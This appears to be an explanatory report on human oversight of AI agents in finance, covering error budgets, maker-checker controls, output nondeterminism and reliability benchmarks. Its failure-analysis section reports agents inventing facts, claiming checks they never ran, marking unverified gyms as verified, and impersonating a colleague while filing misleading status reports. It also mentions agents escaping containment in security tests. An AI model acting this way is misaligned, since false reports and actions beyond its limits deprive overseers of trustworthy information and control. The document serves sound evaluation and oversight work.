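# Human oversight of AI agents where almost no errors are allowed

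## Near-zero error, AI agents and the places a person can stand

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can act through software tools, for example by posting an entry in a ledger or releasing a payment. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, a fragment at a time, and the tools turn that text into actions. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the AI-measurement consortium MLCommons, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots on the grounds that an agent can change things outside the conversation by calling other programs, writing files and committing code.

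Organisations are using AI agents in payments, accounting, trading, credit and medicine. In much of that work, one serious error in several thousand cases is too many, and a model working alone errs far more often. Human oversight is one way to bring the error rate down to an acceptable level. People approve the agent's actions, watch them as they happen or check them afterwards, usually alongside fixed rules in ordinary software.

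### One invoice, five steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. (The company and its figures are invented.) An invoice for a replacement pump motor arrives by email. The agent reads it and extracts the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and bank details. It looks up the purchase order and checks its quantity and price against the invoice. It decides whether the motor counts as a repair or as new equipment, and chooses the ledger account to charge on that basis. It prepares the payment, filling in the payee, bank account, amount and date. Then it releases the payment, and the company's bank sends the money.

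Until the payment is released, every mistake is still in the company's own systems, where a clerk can correct it in a minute. After that, correcting it may mean asking a stranger for the money back. Mistakes also carry through to later steps, so if the agent misreads one digit of the bank account number at the start, the money can end up in the wrong place even if every later step goes perfectly.

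Conventional payment software gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and, in normal use, draws one from that distribution. For the pump motor, it might give "repairs" 97% and "equipment" 3%. A correct answer is then likely but not guaranteed, and over a hundred runs of the same invoice, the model would book the motor as equipment about three times. An operator can set the model to always take the most likely answer, but that only reduces the variation. The model will still make mistakes on invoices where its most likely answer is wrong, whether because of a blurred scan or a gap in what it learned.

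In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this variation between runs. They run the same task several times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 if it always succeeds. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails, so a high score shows that the agent is consistent but not that it is correct.

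### Near-zero error and the error budget

A near-zero-error domain is work in which the tolerable rate of serious errors, often one in ten thousand or lower, is far below what a model achieves unaided. The severity of the errors matters as much as their rate. If an agent makes an error one time in thirty, that is a nuisance when it books motors to the wrong ledger account but a disaster when it sends payments to the wrong bank account.

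Safety engineers handle this by considering severity along with frequency. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds this definition too loose to use as it stands and illustrates the problem with his own bicycle. He is certain to scratch himself on it every couple of months, and there is a small chance that a car will kill him. Combining the certainty of injury with the severity of a scratch makes cycling look about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining that certainty with the severity of death makes it look like jumping off a tall building. Ladkin prefers an older approach, named after the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, which in its simplest form multiplies each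 possible loss by its own probability and adds up the results.

In a finance department, that sum can be the same for a manageable loss and a ruinous one. A hundred miscoded ledger entries that cost $50 each to fix come to $5,000, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million to a fraudster, but only the second could put a small company out of business. Rabanser and colleagues face the same problem when they score agents. They multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, but leave the result out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a respectable average.

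The practical answer is to count errors of different severity separately. An error budget is the number of errors of a given severity that the organisation accepts in a given period. The invented company makes 10,000 supplier payments a month, averaging $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million. Without checks, its agent gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 payments a month, worth $500,000 if they are of average size. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong payee, is for the wrong amount, or pays the same invoice a second time. Booking a motor as equipment does not count. The company's error budget is one wrong payment a month, or one in 10,000, so the human and other checks around the agent have to stop 99 of every 100 wrong payments.

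If errors are independent and occur at a rate of exactly one in 10,000, about 26% of months will still have two or more. To stay within its error budget in nearly every month, the company needs a true error rate well below the one the budget seems to imply.

### What aviation and industrial safety ask for

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner makers, ties the acceptable frequency of a failure to its severity. Major failures, which significantly reduce safety margins, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, is about once in 10 million flight hours. For catastrophic failures, which usually destroy the aircraft, it is about once in a billion flight hours, aviation's familiar target.

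The limit of one per billion flight hours comes from the 1960s, when the British authority certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for systems. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one per billion hours. The figure therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. Besides meeting the figure, designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and ensure that no such single failure is catastrophic.

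IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as the mechanism that lowers the barriers at a level crossing, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 4 allows between one dangerous failure in a billion hours and one in 100 million, according to Ladkin. SIL 1, the least demanding, allows between one in a million hours and one in 100,000. A separate scale covers functions needed less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. On that scale, SIL 4 means between one failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000, according to a reference poster by the instrument maker PR electronics. Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a failure probability below one in 100,000. Their figure has no unit and matches neither scale.

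The choice of scale changes how strict the invented company's error budget looks. One wrong payment in 10,000 seems to fall at the edge of SIL 4, but only on the scale for rarely used functions, and this agent releases about one payment a minute during the working day. Converted to an hourly rate, with 730 hours in an average month, the budget looks far less strict.

| Target | Highest rate allowed, per hour |
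|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition, airliner (FAA) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| SIL 4 function (Ladkin) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Hazardous failure condition, airliner (FAA) | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| SIL 1 function (Ladkin) | 1 in 100,000 |
| One wrong supplier payment a month (invented example) | about 1 in 730 |

The payment budget is more than a hundred times looser than the weakest SIL. That is defensible, since IEC 61508 concerns injury to people and a misdirected $5,000 is often recoverable, but it does not make the budget easy to meet. Ladkin reports the software engineer Martyn Thomas's observation that even a limit of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, which is too loose to qualify for any SIL, is hard to achieve.

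Finance has no comparable table for agents. Hsu and colleagues, whose lead author once headed the OCC, the US national bank regulator, find no shared framework for describing or testing how reliable a financial agent is, so each institution sets its own limits. Guidance that the US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes agents from the rules for managing model risk. Finance relies on procedures instead. PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026), a report on the OCC's concerns, describes two things for the sending bank to verify when a supplier's bank account changes, one of which concerns the name on the new account. A rule like this requires a check at a dangerous moment but doesn't set an acceptable number of failures, so the company has to choose that number itself.

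### Maker-checker and the three positions

The oldest of these procedures is maker-checker, which bars whoever prepares a transaction from approving it. A clerk enters the payment, and a supervisor with a separate login releases it. The rule guards against slips and theft, because money can leave wrongly only if both people fail or conspire. It has the same logic as aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures, and both rules depend on failures being independent. The FAA counts several failures as one unless someone can show they are independent. By that standard, a supervisor who looks only at the clerk's summary and never at the invoice hardly counts as a second check.

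When an agent does the work, the software is the maker and a person can remain the checker. In the Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, George Lee of Goldman Sachs says the bank uses human "checkers", particularly in sensitive workflows, because of "the probabilistic nature of the technology". This kind of arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase has several meanings. Axios lists three, ranging from a person who simply gives a chatbot instructions to one who audits the finished work, so it is clearer to ask where the person stands in relation to the action.

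With **approval before the action**, the payment waits until a reviewer approves it. Hsu and colleagues describe a loan agent that pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. In their scheme, the reviewer must see exactly which record or account the action will affect. This is maker-checker in its original form, and the only one of the three positions in which a person examines every payment before money moves. It is also the slowest, and a reviewer who clicks "approve" from habit adds delay without protection. Hsu and colleagues would treat logs showing that reviewers approve reflexively as proof that the control has failed.

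**Watching with the power to stop.** The agent goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. The invented company could hold each prepared payment in a queue for half an hour while an employee watches with a stop button. At one payment a minute, the employee may well notice forty payments to the same supplier but will probably miss one wrong digit. The delay is essential because if the agent releases payments instantly, the employee can prevent further mistakes but can't stop the one already on the screen.

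**A person can check the agent's work afterwards** by comparing the payments with the invoices and the bank statement. Some work can only be checked this way. Card-fraud systems accept or decline a purchase within milliseconds, so Hsu and colleagues have them act only within preset rules and notify a person afterwards. A later check cannot prevent the first loss, but it can catch a duplicate payment while the supplier is still willing to return it, and it shows the company how often its agent is wrong.

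Aviation rules give reason for caution about all three. The FAA lets an aircraft maker rely on the crew to handle a failing system only if doing so takes no exceptional skill and leaves the crew's workload manageable. Even then, the agency does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. A company that counts human review as 99% effective in its error budget is making the kind of estimate that the FAA does not consider feasible for pilots.

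### How far banks have gone

Agents are already common inside large banks. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building them on its internal platform, Eliza, which supports more than 125 live AI uses, according to Hsu and colleagues. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, after humans review them.

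The number of people building agents, twenty thousand, is weak evidence of how many agents do anything consequential without a person. In both the DBS and Stripe examples, software prepares work for people. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating banks' adoption claims cautiously, because there is no clear definition of an agent and no settled way to measure the return.

Even so, the work is moving closer to customers. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails BNY at 2 a.m. New York time about an unsettled transfer, and an agent that can read the message and pull the records within limits the bank sets. PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026) reports that in December, executives at the Canadian bank BMO were promoting agents for servicing cards.

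Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that besides assessing an agent's abilities, a bank must determine how much to delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene. Some banks have set firm limits on what they delegate to agents that customers bring from outside. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks now turn away a customer's agent that uses the customer's login. Outside agents may see accounts but may not move money on their own.

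## Why a capable model still misses the target

The invented company's agent gets 99 payments in 100 right. That is respectable for software that reads documents written by other people, but it is still 100 times as many wrong payments as the error budget allows. Better models will reduce some of these errors, but others depend on how a provider runs its computers or on what the company forgot to write down.

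### The same invoice, a different answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, scoring every candidate before picking one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. Even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the top-scoring token and should therefore give the same output every time, the same invoice often gives different outputs.

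*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same input. Computers keep only so many digits of a number and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the big number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions changes with the size of the batch. The same invoice can therefore come out differently on a busy Monday morning than at midnight, solely because the number of other requests on the server is different.

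Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses matched. With these routines, a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

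Both birthplaces are correct, but rounding can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across different hardware and batch sizes, even though the model always took its top-scoring token. A tiny difference early in the model's reasoning can change everything after it. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation.

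*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) examined where the changes happen by having a very small model make 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text on its own and then in batches of 32. Only 62 choices (0.19%) changed, and in all of them the top two candidates had been almost tied. The answer for the pump motor is therefore fairly unlikely to change while "repairs" leads "equipment" by 97% to 3%, but the answer for an invoice on which the model is close to evenly split is more likely to. A low rate per token also adds up over a long answer. When small models were tested on school mathematics problems, 54% of their answers differed somewhere between the single and batched runs.

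They also found that the effect of batch size can depend on text length. One model gave identical scores at every batch size they tried when the text was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens about half of its choices shifted slightly in the smaller batches. A company whose test invoices all happened to be 512 tokens long would wrongly conclude that it had no problem.

Operators of the newest models may not be able to lower the temperature. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out, and some values produce an error. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows a GPT-5 model accepting only the default value.

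### A repeatable answer can be repeatably wrong

Banks care about repeatability because an auditor may ask them to reproduce a decision months later. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested repeatability on three finance tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, turning plain-English requests into database queries, and writing short client summaries with a fixed disclaimer. They ran each task 16 times on each of five models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. Outputs counted as identical only if they matched character for character. The number in most of the model names below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

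| Model | Filings, temperature 0 | Queries, temperature 0 | Summaries, temperature 0 | Filings, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Mistral-Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The data don't fully support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that banks should use the small models for regulated work such as credit decisions, or their labelling of the largest model as non-compliant. The study included only one model of that size, so it can't show whether size or something else caused the poor score. With 16 runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. Requiring an exact text match also penalises a model for harmless rewording.

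The bigger problem is that the study, by its own description, measured "repeatability, not correctness". Suppose the invented company's agent reads a smudged 8 in a supplier's bank account number as a 3. If it does so on every run, it would score 100% on this test while sending the money to the wrong account each time. In one way that is worse than a random error, which misdirects a single payment, because a repeatable misreading misdirects the payment for every invoice with the same smudge until somebody notices. Repeatability helps an engineer reproduce and fix the fault, but running the invoice again won't reveal it.

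An agent may reach the same decision every time but take different steps to get there. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examines 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic finance tasks. In one task, handling faulty data records, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 tried each of 50 cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one also called the tool that escalates the case to a human. A payment agent could likewise approve payment for the pump motor in three runs but look up the purchase order in only one.

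### Small errors over twenty steps

The five stages of a supplier payment break down into smaller steps, such as opening the attachment, reading each field and searching for the purchase order. Say there are 20 of them (the number is invented, like the rest of the example). If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a slip at any step spoils the payment, then the chance of getting through two steps is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting through all *n* is

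success = *p*ⁿ

The agent succeeds on 99% of payments, so *p* is the twentieth root of 0.99, or about 0.9995, which means about one error in every 2,000 steps. To meet the budget, *p* has to be at least the twentieth root of 0.9999, which allows about one error in every 200,000 steps. The error rate per step therefore has to fall by a factor of 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to a threshold *s*, which is roughly ln *s* / ln *p*. For the payment agent, that is nearly 1,400 steps at a threshold of 50%. At 99.99%, it is a fifth of a step, so the agent can't complete even one step with that reliability. Published figures for how long agents can work often use the 50% threshold, so a finance department can learn very little from them about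 its own error budget.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly matter. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a correct total in fewer than half of the runs, compared with the 86% expected from a steady 99% accuracy per turn.

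To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors these answers contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a model that sees many mistakes in its earlier answers tends to make more. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, even when every previous answer was wrong.

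*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent errors only "a useful null model". One of its examples is a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop and rarely recovers. At the invented company, errors would then come in clumps. An agent that makes no wrong payments for nineteen months and twenty in the next averages one a month, but in the twentieth month it makes twenty times as many as its error budget allows.

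Agents can lower their error rate by correcting their own mistakes. An agent that catches half its mistakes before they do any damage halves its error rate, but it would have to catch 99 in 100 to reach the target error rate by this route alone. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the complete records of 95 failed runs. In several, the agents repaired a real error before a different one caused the run to fail. But in 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the fatal error before the failure, and the agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 19 they mentioned the evidence and carried on. These figures do show that an agent may not use evidence it already has. They can't give a recovery rate, because the sample excludes every run in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed, and no human has checked the annotations.

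### Wording and format

A model's scores depend on all the text in its input, including the phrasing of the instructions and the layout of the invoice. If a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied options scores higher, a reworded instruction can too, because it changes the input itself.

Khatchadourian and Franco found in earlier work that temperature zero wasn't enough to keep outputs stable, partly because the search step returned passages from the filings in varying order. They fixed this with a strict sorting rule. Output format also mattered, since a database query leaves less room for variation than a paragraph. At temperature 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical queries every time, although all five varied on the free-text questions.

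Some instructions have more than one reasonable reading. Suppose the pump motor costs $5,000 and the company has already paid a $1,000 deposit. An agent told to "pay the invoice total" may send $5,000 on one run and $4,000 on another, and only $4,000 is right. Chen and colleagues cite a study of agents that operate computers. It lists this kind of ambiguity as one of three reasons why an agent that succeeds once may fail on an unchanged retry. The company can at least rewrite an ambiguous instruction once it knows about the problem.

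The software that reads the agent's answer can also cause errors. In Khatchadourian's experiments, it recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the output, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. The defaults were cautious ("investigate" and "quarantine"), but a payment system that defaulted to "approve" would approve a transfer because of a formatting error.

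### Mistakes that look like finished work

A language model can fill in a purchase order number even when its search for the order failed, because it has learned to produce likely text and completed forms usually have a number in that box. A clerk who couldn't find the order would usually leave the box empty or attach a note, but the model's invented number looks just like a real one.

About a quarter of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied began when an agent made up a fact or a search result, or claimed a check it had never done. Some agents passed a dummy file name to a tool, which then reported success. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and reported the gyms as verified anyway. Fabrication started 39% of the failures in one system and 7% in another, so the software around the model has some influence on how often this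 happens.

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report was well written and, taken alone, accurate, so a supervisor reading any one of them would have had no reason to step in.

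Sometimes the model doesn't produce the final answer. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs of one agent system and found that a content filter had crashed the component directing the work in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### What nobody told the agent

Suppose the company's plant manager collected the pump motor in person, paid for it with a company card, and left the receipt in a van. A week later, the supplier's system sends the usual invoice. The invoice is genuine and matches the purchase order, and the ledger shows no earlier payment. The agent pays it, which is correct according to every record it can see, but the company has now paid for the motor twice.

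Even a very capable agent can't infer a fact that left no trace in the records. It might ask whether anybody has already paid this invoice, but nothing about the invoice gives it a reason to ask, and asking 10,000 times a month would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Information also gets lost between one piece of software and the next. In 10 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent acting as manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents answering never received the real question. In a few of the 95, the brief itself was defective, and the agent could not have known.

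### Will better models remove the problem?

There is a good case that newer models will remove much of this problem. Much of the evidence above comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Sinha and colleagues found that making errors led models to make more errors, but this weakness disappeared in models that reason before answering, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always does. They also measured how many additions a model could carry out in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

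They also argue that ordinary benchmarks understate progress, because a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can finish. The research organisation METR found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If errors are independent, doubling that length means halving the error rate per step. The payment agent needs a hundredfold improvement, which is between six and seven halvings, so at that pace it would reach its allowed error rate in just under four years.

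That forecast relies heavily on the trend, and Chen and colleagues caution that researchers still dispute whether the trend extends from benchmark tasks to messier real work. The trend also tracks tasks that models fail half the time, and progress on those may not bring an equal reduction in rare errors on tasks they almost always get right. GPT-5 got through 2,176 steps with 80% accuracy, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps if errors are independent. At 20 steps per payment, that makes roughly 20 wrong payments a month, when the target allows only one. The test was also simpler than real invoice work, since it involved adding small numbers from a list, with no blurred scans or missing purchase orders. Newer models should do better, but even if invoices were as simple as that test, meeting the target would require an error rate about twenty times lower than GPT-5's.

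Growth in the number of payments can cancel out gains in accuracy. The expected number of wrong payments is the error rate multiplied by the number of payments, and a company has reason to give an agent more work as it becomes cheaper and more reliable. If the company's agent becomes ten times as accurate but handles 100,000 payments a month instead of 10,000, it still makes 100 wrong payments a month. To stay within the limit of one wrong payment a month, its error rate must now be no more than one in 100,000, rather than one in 10,000.

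The company could let its error budget grow with its volume, on the grounds that a business ten times the size can absorb ten times the losses. This is reasonable for $5,000 payments that the bank can often recover. It is much harder to defend for errors that could close the company or harm a patient, because handling a million other cases correctly does not reduce the harm to that patient.

Missing information sets a minimum error rate, however capable the model is. If five in every 10,000 payments go wrong for reasons like the receipt in the van, the company would still make five wrong payments a month even if the model made no mistakes of its own.

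## Measuring the agent's error rate before launch

The invented company puts its agent's error rate at 1%. To measure this before the agent handles real payments, a company has to run it on invoices whose correct treatment is already known and count the mistakes. A few hundred invoices are enough to detect a 1% error rate, but showing that the rate is as low as one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of invoices.

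### What counts as an error

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The company should therefore define failures and grade them by severity before it runs any test. It should keep a separate tally of errors that don't count against the error budget, such as miscoded motors.

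The definitions should also cover how the agent reached its result. Pan and colleagues treat an unauthorised action or a privacy breach as a failure, whatever the outcome. By that standard, an agent fails if it pays the right amount without opening the purchase order, even though a simple accuracy score would count the case as a success. They also count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. An agent could therefore get a perfect record by handing every invoice to a person, so the company should report the share of cases handed over next to the share that went wrong.

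Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to work out which errors to look for. They go through the system part by part and list how each part can fail, what would cause the failure, how anybody would notice, and what would limit the damage. For the payment agent, one entry is "The supplier record is out of date", which suggests a test case in which the supplier changed banks last week.

### Choosing the cases

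Most test cases can come from the company's archive of past invoices, together with the emails, orders and ledger entries as they stood at the time. The agent works on copies of the company's systems that have no connection to the bank, because Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

An archive holds few examples of the rare cases that do the most harm, so testers add more and correct for it afterwards. Suppose one invoice in 100 arrives with changed bank details, and the company tests 500 ordinary invoices and 500 with changed details. The agent gets four of the ordinary ones wrong and 100 of the others. Its raw error rate is 10.4%, about ten times what the company would see in real use. Weighting each group by its true share gives

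0.99 × 0.8% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1%

The same sum shows that the one invoice in 100 with changed bank details causes about a fifth of all wrong payments.

The accounting test in *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers cases more systematically. It has 480 ordinary records, four for every combination of eight industries, three period lengths and five levels of difficulty. Another 230 records contain a deliberate contradiction of one of 23 kinds, such as an invoice whose total doesn't match its contents. For these records, the correct response is to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. A payment test needs cases like these too, because a set of only payable invoices can't show whether the agent withholds payment when it should.

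If the company's clerks handled one past invoice in 200 wrongly, the answer key has 50 mistakes per 10,000 invoices, while the error budget allows one. Somebody can re-examine every invoice on which the agent and the key disagree, but that won't reveal the invoices that both got wrong. The key also has to include what the company learned later, because the ledger on the day supported paying the invoice for the pump motor, which the plant manager had already bought with a company card.

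Published tests can contain wrong answers too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, and discarded 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Without the faulty tasks, the models' confidence ratings looked more accurate in almost every case, because a wrong answer key makes a model that is confidently right look overconfident.

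### Repeating each case

Because the same invoice can produce different outputs, one run per case isn't enough. Two measures summarise repeated runs. **pass@k** is the share of tasks that an agent gets right at least once in *k* attempts, and **pass^k** is the share that it gets right in every one of *k* attempts. For a single task with success probability *p* on each attempt, and independent attempts,

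pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of getting eight in a row right, and is nearly certain to get at least one right. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, because an agent could also average 90% by always solving nine tasks out of ten and never solving the tenth.

| Agent (invented) | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
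|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task nine times in ten | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never solves the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

pass@k is a fair measure where something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on eight versions of a program. A finance department pays each invoice once and has no answer key, so a correct answer on some other attempt is no use to it. Its error budget depends on the single-attempt rate, which is the same for both agents in the table. What pass^8 adds is a hint about the remedy. If the agent always fails on the same invoices, the company can find out what they have in common and send that kind to a clerk. If the failures move around from run to run, there's no such group to send.

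Testers should also vary the conditions, for example by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, renaming database fields, or making a tool time out, because all of these will happen in real use. They should account for every planned run, including those that crashed. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a banking simulation in which the model that proposed an action also had to allow or block it in a separate check. Of the verdicts the model returned, 98% were in a valid form. But many requests were too large to reach the model, and it gave valid decisions on only 70% of the actions it was supposed to judge.

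### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models this way, all released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 from GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways. In separate runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed formats, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

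They grouped the results under four headings. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on every run, robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps under the rewordings and faults, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording the tasks hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different web search. Models became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed.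 This limits the use of confidence scores for choosing which cases to send to a person.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scoring. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while a better one that solves it four times in five gets 0.36. This doesn't make the finding wrong, since an agent that fails at random one time in five is hard to manage. But newer models can make fewer mistakes than older ones even when the reliability score stays flat. In the safety results, the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench.

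The most common violation in that test, for every model, was a wrong amount of money, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. This happened more often than unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks or giving in to a customer's pleas. That is a concern for a payment agent, although GPT-4o judged the results, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges have reliability problems of their own. The test also had only 26 tasks, so a model that handled all of them perfectly could still have an error rate of around 11%.

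### Accounting under strict grading

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a finance department's work than airline refunds are. Its 160 tasks are set in ten made-up companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The AI-data company Mercor built the test with Ramp, and 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience took part. An agent gets a short request like one a manager might send, then has to find the relevant files (seven or eight on average) and report its figures. In the July 2026 results, nine models attempted each task eight times, for 11,520 runs in all.

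Claude Fable 5 had the best mean score, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model scored above 2.6% on pass^8, or about four of the 160 tasks. The highest pass@8 was 21.5%, and for 93 of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run.

The 2.6% comes from a very strict test. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 14, so leaving out a side remark fails the task just as a wrong total does. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would pass about half the tasks on one run and fewer than 1% on all eight runs.

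The grader, another language model, also adds errors. When Benchek and colleagues compared it with a panel of experts, it wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the answers had met, or 2.6%. If these errors were random, a flawless answer with 14 criteria would pass about 70% of the time, and a flawless agent would score only about 5% on pass^8. The real ceiling should be higher, because the grader probably tends to repeat its verdict when given the same answer again, and it also passes some criteria that it should fail. Even so, 2.6% is weaker evidence about the agents than a reader might assume. The 93 tasks that no agent solved are stronger evidence, because random grading errors are unlikely to spoil a correct answer in all 72 attempts at a task.

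The builders also picked tasks on which three leading models did badly, so the scores don't estimate how often an agent errs on everyday bookkeeping. They are more useful as a guide to the kinds of error that remain. Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models by cause, and none failed because the model mishandled a tool. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In a sample task, Muse Spark 1.1 checked that a ledger balanced at zero and concluded that three entries needed new labels but no amounts needed correcting. The ledger balanced because somebody had booked $23,500 of lawyers' fees to a different account, and a payment agent that made this sort of mistake would leave records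 that looked correct.

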